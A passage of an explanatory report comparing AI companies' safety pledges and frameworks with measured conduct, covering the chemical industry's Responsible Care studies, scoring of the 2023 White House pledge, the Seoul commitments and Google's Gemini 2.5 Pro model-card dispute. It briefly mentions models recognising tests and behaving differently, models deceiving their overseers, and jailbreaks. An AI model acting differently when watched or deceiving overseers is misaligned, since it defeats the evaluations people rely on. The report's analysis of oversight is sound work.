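# Do AI companies' safety commitments translate into measured safety performance?

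## What AI companies promise about safety and what outsiders can measure

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments, researchers and some of the companies' own staff worry that these models could do severe harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act in ways its makers cannot control. In response, the companies have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities, add protections where the tests show a need, let outsiders examine the models, and publish the results. The question for this report is whether companies that promise more, or in better detail, have safer models.

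Three leading developers include safety in their descriptions of themselves. Anthropic, in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, calls itself a "safety-first company" and hopes to start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safest systems. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, describes safety as "core to our mission". Google DeepMind, in *Responsibility & Safety*, says it wants "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". These are statements of aims, so no test result could contradict them. Other promises are specific enough to check, at least in part.

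### Four kinds of promise

Mission statements are the least binding kind of safety commitment, since a company can rewrite its own whenever it likes. As a non-profit, OpenAI had to state its mission to the US tax authority every year, and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the wording across all nine filings. Every version up to 2023 contained the word "safe" or "safely". The filing for 2024 contains neither, and gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety, and argued that it would make the boards harder to hold to account. OpenAI said it had changed the words to serve the same goal. The filings cannot settle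 that disagreement, because they contain nothing about whether OpenAI tested its models less carefully in 2024 than in 2023.

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about safety that no law requires the company to make or keep. In the 2023 White House pledge, for instance, leading developers promised the US government to test their models before release. A pledge is firmer than a mission statement because it commits a company to particular actions, and a company that publicly breaks one loses some reputation.

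A safety framework is a firmer commitment still. It is a company's published set of rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example, and many other companies published frameworks after a pledge made in Seoul in 2024. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. One such threshold is the point where a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use the model, and security against theft. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as "if-then commitments": if a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold, then the safeguards must be in place. The public learns the test results and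 what safeguards are in place mostly from the system card, also called a model card, which is a report the company publishes with the model.

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They also note that developers decide for themselves, before release, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that outsiders have no established way to validate the decision.

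The firmest kind of promise is a legal duty, which someone other than the company can enforce. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Outside enforcement makes such a duty hard to break, but the duty may not be demanding. When a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can comply easily if that framework is weak.

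### Three kinds of measure and three gaps

Outsiders who want to check these promises can score different things, and published scorecards do not always keep them apart.

A disclosure measure scores what a company has published about its safety work. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) uses this kind of measure for the 2023 pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every one of its peers would score 54%.

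A process measure scores what a company does, such as whether it ran the tests, whether it admitted outside evaluators and how much they could see, and whether it held back a model that failed. These facts are harder to get because most of them are internal to the company. An outcome measure scores how models behave or what harm occurs. Examples are the share of harmful requests a model refuses on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and the number of real incidents.

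The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies on 37 indicators, using model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey that the companies fill in. An overall grade based on this mix of evidence can rise because a company's model behaves better or because the company has published a new policy.

Between a promise and a safe model there are three places where things can go wrong, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

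| Gap | What has gone wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to document | The company pledged to publish something and did not, or published something vaguer than it had promised | A disclosure measure, set against the pledge |
| Document to conduct | The company has a rule on paper and does not follow it | A process measure, set against the document |
| Conduct to outcome | The company follows its rules, and its models still behave badly or do harm | An outcome measure, set against the record of conduct |

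A disclosure score measures only what a company publishes. A company that publishes a long, careful framework and then skips half the tests in it would get a better score than one that runs every test but publishes only two pages. The score is still useful, because outsiders can't check a company's conduct against a rule they haven't seen.

Stelling and colleagues found commitments so vaguely worded that it was difficult to tell whether a company had kept them. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, for example, almost any conduct will satisfy it.

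The third gap would remain even if every company followed its framework exactly. Companies test for dangers partly through red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially when the team had little time or limited access. Outcome measures also have problems. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so a good benchmark score may not carry over to ordinary use. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, it is no longer useful for comparing them. Raw incident counts tend to make the company with the most users look the most dangerous.

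A convincing answer would have to connect safety promises to safety outcomes across many companies. Nobody has yet done that for AI on any scale, but economists and management scholars have done it for another industry that promised to regulate itself.

### The chemical industry's test case

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the whole chemical industry fell, and in the United States the share of people with a favourable view dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices between them.

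Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, looked much like today's AI safety frameworks. Its codes set standards for "inputs but not for outputs" (King and Lenox 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The pollution code called for ongoing waste reductions but let each firm decide how much. Members graded their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the forms. No outside body had to verify these self-assessments, and by the time of the study the industry association had never expelled a member for falling short.

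King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. They had data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. For each facility they added up the releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it is. Then they worked out how much pollution one would expect from a facility of that size, in that branch of the industry, in that year. The difference between actual and expected pollution was the facility's score, and a firm's score was the average over its facilities, weighted by size. Finally they estimated, in simplified form:

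yearly improvement in score = δ × (1 for a member, 0 for a non-member) + the effects of firm size, past pollution and other traits

If the programme worked, δ should be positive. The estimate was −0.045, which means members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The effect is modest, about 6% of the typical spread between firms (one standard deviation) per year. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This stricter method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not improve performance.

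They also found that firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, which makes it harder to compare members with non-members. Members may have lagged because of the programme, or because the firms that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to cut.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join Responsible Care. They could then separate the effect of the programme from the character of the firms that chose it. A firm joins with all its plants. If local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper because Dow must spend the money anyway, and joining also brings its Louisiana plant into the programme. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana. The method assumes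 that cleaner techniques do not spread easily between a firm's plants, which is open to doubt, though they ran statistical checks on it.

Their working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee at members' plants, with a rise of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis. The final estimates, published in 2013, used a larger set of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms. They showed that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme, at a time when the average plant was cutting pollution by about 4% a year. The size of the effect depends on the data and the method, but neither set of estimates showed that the programme reduced pollution on average.

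The programme's accident results were more favourable than its pollution results. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied the same programme over the same years and found that membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 per 100 plants. An evaluation that measured only pollution would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about the programme from one that measured only accidents.

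In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a later piece for the Tuck School of Business, King argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the new rule had no discernible effect on emissions. An auditor can confirm that a firm has the required procedures, but those procedures may do little to reduce emissions.

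These studies were possible because the researchers were unusually lucky with data. Since 1987, US law had required every facility above a modest size to report its toxic releases each year, whether or not its owner belonged to Responsible Care. The facilities did the reporting themselves, and King and Lenox acknowledged that members may have appeared to pollute more simply because they reported more carefully. Most chemical firms never joined, so researchers could compare members with a large group of non-members. They could also compare emissions before and after the programme began, because the records started before it and continued for years afterwards. Both comparisons mattered. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a study of members alone would probably have credited Responsible Care with a decline that was happening anyway.

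King and Lenox thought an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries, and it is hard to do for AI. Researchers have benchmark scores and voluntary incident databases, but no compulsory yearly count of the harm each model does. Models change within months, so researchers seldom have a long record of the same one. The worst problem is finding a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries almost all firms tend to adopt a self-regulation programme at the same time, leaving few outsiders to compare with members. Sixteen AI companies signed the Seoul pledge, according to OpenAI, and the Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, whereas the chemical industry studies had a comparison group of more than a thousand firms that had made no commitment.

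## The 2023 White House pledge, scored company by company

The 2023 White House pledge was the first major safety promise that the top AI companies made to a government. Sixteen companies eventually signed it, and four researchers later scored each one on how well it had kept the pledge. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, so the scores mainly measure how much public evidence each company gave of keeping its promises.

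### What the companies signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In shortened form, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using their own staff and outside experts, for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and bias;
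2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools, so that people can tell when AI made a recording or an image;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limitations and proper uses of each significant new model;
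7. prioritize research on risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so the pledge covers them in a separate commitment.

Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

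The second group signed a slightly different text. In July, the commitments about particular models covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this did not commit a company to red-teaming or reports if its new models stayed behind the leaders. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best existing model. It also acknowledged that companies with different roles in the industry have different responsibilities.

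Neither version of the pledge named anyone to enforce it. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out that they didn't detail who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House called the pledge a first step toward binding obligations. Paul Scharre, a director at the think tank CNAS, likewise said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step was valuable but had to lead to regulation.

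### Wording that is hard to check

Some of the commitments require a specific action. The sixth, for example, requires companies to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, so outsiders can check whether the report exists and read it. The commitment also lists what the report should include, such as the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.

Other commitments use vague verbs. A company that promises to "invest in" cybersecurity keeps its promise by spending any amount. Judging whether a company "prioritizes" research on societal risks requires knowing what else it could have spent the money on, and only insiders see those budgets. The detailed text under the seventh commitment is even vaguer. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with abuse of a product) and to protecting children, without specifying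 what would be enough.

The fourth commitment was fairly concrete but still left companies a lot of leeway. They could meet it with a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bounties that covered AI but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman said that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

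### From eight commitments to 480 scores

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani divided the pledge into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from its text. Seven indicators cover public reporting. Information sharing, watermarking and societal research have four each, while red-teaming, weight security and society's great challenges have three each. The commitment on reporting flaws has two.

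A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found a document it had published showing that it had done what the indicator required. Otherwise it scored 0. A zero could therefore mean that the company had published nothing, or something with too little detail to count.

They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, and used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis. First they gathered each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies by hand. Then they ran a script that asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done on each indicator since the start of 2023, and they read the documents it linked to. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship at the end of 2024, which was o1 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic.

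Two of the four researchers then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score for each. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because about half of the final scores were 1, and two people scoring at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the pledge.

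A company's overall score is simply the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied:

overall score = (indicators satisfied ÷ 30) × 100%

Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment contributes more to the total score if the researchers split it into more indicators. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total, the security of model weights 10%, and the reporting of flaws under 7%. The pledge doesn't rank the commitments this way. When the longer version of the paper averages the indicators within each commitment and then counts the eight commitments equally, the average company's score falls to 49% and Microsoft passes Google for third place.

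### How OpenAI scored on weight security

The commitment on model weights shows how the procedure works in practice. Its headline, the promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", is too vague to score. The paragraph below the headline has three more definite requirements, and each became an indicator:

- keep and use the weights in a suitably secure environment;
- run a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who means to steal the weights;
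- limit access to people who need it for their jobs.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a test for each one. The first required the company to describe controls specifically for protecting the weights, so general good practice in cloud security earned no credit. An insider-threat programme had to cover the company's models or AI services. Access limits had to apply to the weights, not just to data or code.

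OpenAI got two out of three points (67%) on this commitment. It earned one for publishing an account of the secure research environments that protect its weights, and another for describing AccessManager, an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. The researchers found nothing about detecting insider threats. The two points counted toward OpenAI's total of 25 out of 30 (83.3%).

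### The results

The average score ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the paper. The overall scores below are from the version in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The results section of that version gives a mean of 53.3% and a median of 50%. The scores for individual commitments are from the longer version.

| Company | Signed | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security | Public reporting |
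|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| IBM | Sept 2023 | 53% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Nvidia | Sept 2023 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
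| Salesforce | Sept 2023 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Cohere | Sept 2023 | 43% | 33% | 0% | 71% |
| Adobe | Sept 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Palantir | Sept 2023 | 37% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Scale AI | Sept 2023 | 37% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Stability AI | Sept 2023 | 37% | 33% | 0% | 57% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Companies scored lowest on weight security, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. The paper also reports a higher average of 22.9%, which counts Palantir as having full marks. Palantir gets these by default in the longer version's detailed tables, and in the table above, because as far as the researchers know it does not build frontier models. The abstract and Palantir's overall score of 37% use a zero for weight security instead. Anthropic was the only company with published evidence of an insider-threat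 programme.

Scores were also low for flaw reporting (34%) and red-teaming (35%). Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk in the pledge. They were also the only companies with a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the US government, through agreements with its AI Safety Institute. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

At the other end, watermarking averaged 92%, mostly because half the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images. Wang and colleagues automatically gave those companies all four points, worth 13 percentage points of the overall score. Anthropic's 80% and Inflection's 37% both include these points. Without the watermarking indicators, the average company would score about 47%. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84% on this commitment, so the automatic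 points don't fully explain the high average.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group averaged 44.6%. Apple, which had five months between signing and the cut-off, scored 13.3%. The first two groups had similar amounts of time, at least 15 months each. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge was a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. That seems right, because several of the September signatories mainly sell software or services built on AI, and the promise to protect frontier model weights has little relevance to companies without such a model.

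Almost all the companies in the first group belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. The forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the forum, scored 37%. Membership earned points on two of the information-sharing indicators, but this accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between members and non-members. Only sixteen companies were scored, and the larger, richer ones also tended to sign early and join the forum, so the scores can't show which of these factors matters.

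The scores also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because the study has no comparison group of companies that did not sign and no scores from before July 2023. Some points were for work that clearly predated the pledge. Meta earned two of its points under the eighth commitment with a climate research partnership and a teaching programme that it had described in 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a source from 2019. A high score shows that a company's published record is consistent with the pledge, whatever the reason. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report on their progress after six months, partly so that outsiders can see what a company did because of its promise.

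### Silence counted as failure

The obvious objection to the study is that it scores what companies publish, while the pledge is mostly about what they do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence that they were keeping the pledge. A company could guard its model weights extremely well and still score zero because it published nothing about how. It might have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief.

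The objection is weaker for red-teaming than for weights. Under the first commitment, the companies promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in their public reports, but they made no such promise about weights. A company that doesn't disclose those procedures has therefore broken part of the pledge.

Wang and colleagues reply that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made these promises publicly and say they support transparency. Using only the companies' own documents also treats them all alike, since each company controls its own score. On weights, Wang and colleagues concede that complete openness could undermine security. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so they infer that the others could disclose more without making theft easier.

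This is a good argument for more disclosure, but a zero is still not evidence of weak security. The reasons given for individual scores in the longer version suggest that some zeros depend on phrasing. Cohere had written that only authorised employees who need access for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, but it got no point because it had not mentioned model weights. Anthropic lost a point in the same way. A zero seems fairer for Meta, which said that it intended to put insider-threat detection in place but gave no evidence of having done so.

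Stability AI releases its model weights openly, so there is nothing to steal after release. The pledge does cover unreleased weights, and Stability AI had published nothing about those. But if Palantir can receive full marks because the commitment hardly applies to it, Stability AI has some claim to similar treatment.

Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero on the whole red-teaming commitment because it had not shown which risks they covered or how it organised them. Cohere got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. Both decisions follow from the written criteria, but few people would conclude from them that Cohere tests its own models more rigorously than Salesforce does.

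The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the companies directly in December 2024, but the answers about model weights were not very informative. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, explained how customers can encrypt and protect their own data but did not mention model weights. Google's reply, which the Brennan Center released together with Schrantz's, addressed each commitment in turn. On weights, it referred to Google's general security framework and central security teams but gave no detail about who can access the weights or how Google monitors for insider threats. Neither answer would have earned a point under the criteria Wang and colleagues used.

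A high score can mislead too. OpenAI got full marks for its bug bounty because, according to Wang and colleagues, it had expanded the scheme to include problems with its models, but Stein-Perlman had told Transformer that the bounty excluded them. OpenAI's perfect score for red-teaming rests largely on the system card for o1. A whistleblower had told the Washington Post that OpenAI squeezed the testing of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into a week and planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said. Wang and colleagues' rules barred them from using that account because it came from a leak. It also concerns a different model, so it does not prove the red-teaming score wrong. But it is evidence about OpenAI's conduct, and a company's own documents are unlikely to contain evidence of bad conduct.

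So the scores are best read as a measure of how far the public can check the pledge, and it mostly can't check weight security. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that in the end "we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

### After January 2025

Donald Trump became president in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the pledge, but no one cancelled the pledge itself. The companies had written that they intended it to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, a condition that does not depend on who is president. OpenAI had reprinted the text, including that sentence, on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. But only the White House had been in a position to remind companies of what they had signed, and it never set up a way to monitor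 them. A 2026 White House accord with AI companies was a separate agreement.

On 28 January 2025, eight days after the change of administration, Schrantz wrote that Amazon was still investing in safety and security in line with the commitments. About a month later, Anthropic removed them from the transparency section of its website, a deletion noticed by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that the missing promises included sharing information about AI risks and researching bias, while a separate Biden-era pledge about AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour the 2023 commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From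 Website* (2025).

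## The 2024 Seoul pledge and the safety frameworks it produced

The White House pledge committed AI companies to test their models and report what they found, but it did not require them to hold back a model that did badly. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies promised to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish the rules they would use, and most of today's safety frameworks came after that promise.

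### What the companies promised in Seoul

The text of the pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. In shortened form, the companies promised to:

1. assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check whether a model has crossed them;
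3. explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds;
4. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
5. keep investing in their ability to do all this;
6. assign people and resources to it;
7. be open with the public about how they are carrying it out;
8. explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

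The signatories had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework showing how they were meeting these commitments. They also reaffirmed the White House commitments in nearly the same words, including the promise to "publicly report" what their models can and cannot do.

The fourth promise was new, since nothing in the White House pledge would have stopped a release. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. For example, a company could set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that guides a novice through every step of making a known pathogen, and then release a model that helps with nine steps out of ten without breaking the promise.

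The pledge limits this freedom a little. Companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of situations they would find intolerable. According to a note at the end of the text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the note doesn't specify who should be able to do this.

Other parts of the text give companies more discretion. Companies may keep information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that is slightly behind can argue that they don't apply to it. Companies may also change their approach later if they announce the change and explain why.

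### Who published a framework

The UK government added signatories to the list on 7 February 2025. Stelling and colleagues identified twelve signatories that had published a safety framework and six that had not. IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul, are in neither group.

| | Signed in May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
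| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, Minimax |
| Not classified | IBM, Samsung | |

At least 20 companies signed the pledge, and 12 of them produced the safety framework they had promised. Mistral and Zhipu both build general-purpose language models, so they can't easily argue that the pledge has little to do with their business. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed nor published a framework. Seventeen Chinese companies have reportedly signed a separate commitment to write frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues could not find any published ones.

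At least four companies met the February deadline, but these figures don't show the total. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks before the other signatories. Meta published its own on 3 February 2025. xAI released a draft that month but did not publish a final version until August.

The pledge did not prompt every framework, since Anthropic had published its first in September 2023. But nine more companies published frameworks after the first three, and a shared public deadline probably contributed. This is better evidence than the White House scores that a pledge had an effect, although the only change was in what the companies published.

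### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had its framework out early, so the first serious accusation that it had broken the Seoul pledge concerned a model card.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and announced that it beat rival models on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google's practice was to release such a model in a limited way, use feedback to improve it, and publish a card with the finished product. Doshi also said that Google had already run safety tests. But TIME later reported that Google had opened the model to all of its free users days before this interview. Google had hundreds of millions of free users, so it is hard to call the release limited.

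On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to break the promises Google had made to the White House and in Seoul. The model was almost certainly powerful enough for the White House pledge to cover it.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model, and was mostly about performance. Its safety section compared the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro on everyday problems, such as how often it broke Google's content rules. Google listed tests for dangerous capabilities among the evaluations it had carried out, but gave no results and said a report on the subject was "coming soon". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom. Google told the magazine that any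 suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google added the missing results on 28 April, 34 days after the release. They covered the four areas in its framework: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research, and models that deceive the people overseeing them. The Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card, as updated on 9 May, reports that the model had not reached any of Google's "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. The model had, however, reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the real threshold as an early warning. This was the most important safety finding, and the public learned of it only after people had been using the model for more than a month. Google concluded that its models might reach the real threshold "in the foreseeable future", and said it would test more often and speed up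 its work on safeguards.

Google also revised some of its everyday safety figures in May. In the April card, the model was 12.6 percentage points better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions while staying safe. In the May card, the same model's gain was 4.3 points because Google had changed its evaluations. Google warned readers not to compare the new figures with those in earlier cards. As this change shows, companies choose how to measure the safety improvements they report.

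On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers for every release along with the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (the government body that tests advanced models), had checked Gemini 2.5.

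### Did Google break the pledge?

The answer depends on the promise. Google promised to assess its models before deploying them and says it did, and nothing in the public record contradicts this. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of this commitment, by reporting late and omitting outside testing from the first model card.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for the promise to "publicly report" a model's capabilities. Google did report them eventually, so it can argue that it kept the promise. The wording allows that reading, but it is hard to accept in practice because a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model.

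PauseAI has a stronger case on the eighth promise, to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google did not answer Fortune's questions in April about the AI Security Institute. When it updated the card later that month, it mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. It did not tell TIME until August that they included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model after its release. The pledge required Google to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", but not to give the government early access, so a sentence saying that the institute had not yet seen the model would have been enough. The eighth promise has no deadline either, but Google took five months and answered only after repeated questions, and that is hard to reconcile with the promise.

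The dispute is about whether Google's documentation met its promise. It isn't evidence that Google skipped tests or that Gemini 2.5 Pro was more dangerous than its rivals.

### What counts as a release

Much of the argument was about when a model counts as released. Google could choose from at least three dates: the experimental release in March, the "preview" in April, and the later launch of the finished product. Its policy was to publish one full technical report per model family, after the finished product was generally available. Nolan dates the full report to late June, three months after people could first use the model.

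The labels "preview" and "experimental" had little to do with differences between models. Google's April card was for the "preview", but its benchmark results came from the experimental model of 25 March. In May Google changed the model's name in the card from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". The card therefore covered the model that Google had described as too experimental to need one.

A pledge to publish a report "on release" is therefore weak unless it defines "release." The parliamentarians' definition, public access, would work better because anyone can check when a model became available and when its card appeared. It would not cover models that a company uses only internally, which could also be stolen or cause harm, so a complete rule would need to set a reporting deadline for those models too.

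Other companies have used similar gaps. OpenAI released a tool called Deep Research in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days late, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, relying on the meaning of "frontier" rather than "release". It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI had other models that did better on many benchmarks.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

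Stelling and colleagues, working with the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed how good the companies' frameworks were, rather than just whether they had been published. The study first appeared in December 2025. The figures here are from the 2026 revision, which changed some scores by a point or two.

The 65 criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the researchers on the study, which adapted risk management standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The basic idea is that a company should first state how much harm it is willing to risk, and then work backwards from that limit to its tests and safeguards. For an AI company this would mean four steps:

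- set a limit, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage;
- choose a measurable warning sign, such as a certain score on a test of hacking ability;
- decide how strong the safeguards must be once a model reaches that score, for example that attempts to get around them succeed less than 1% of the time;
- show in advance why those safeguards would keep the risk under the limit.

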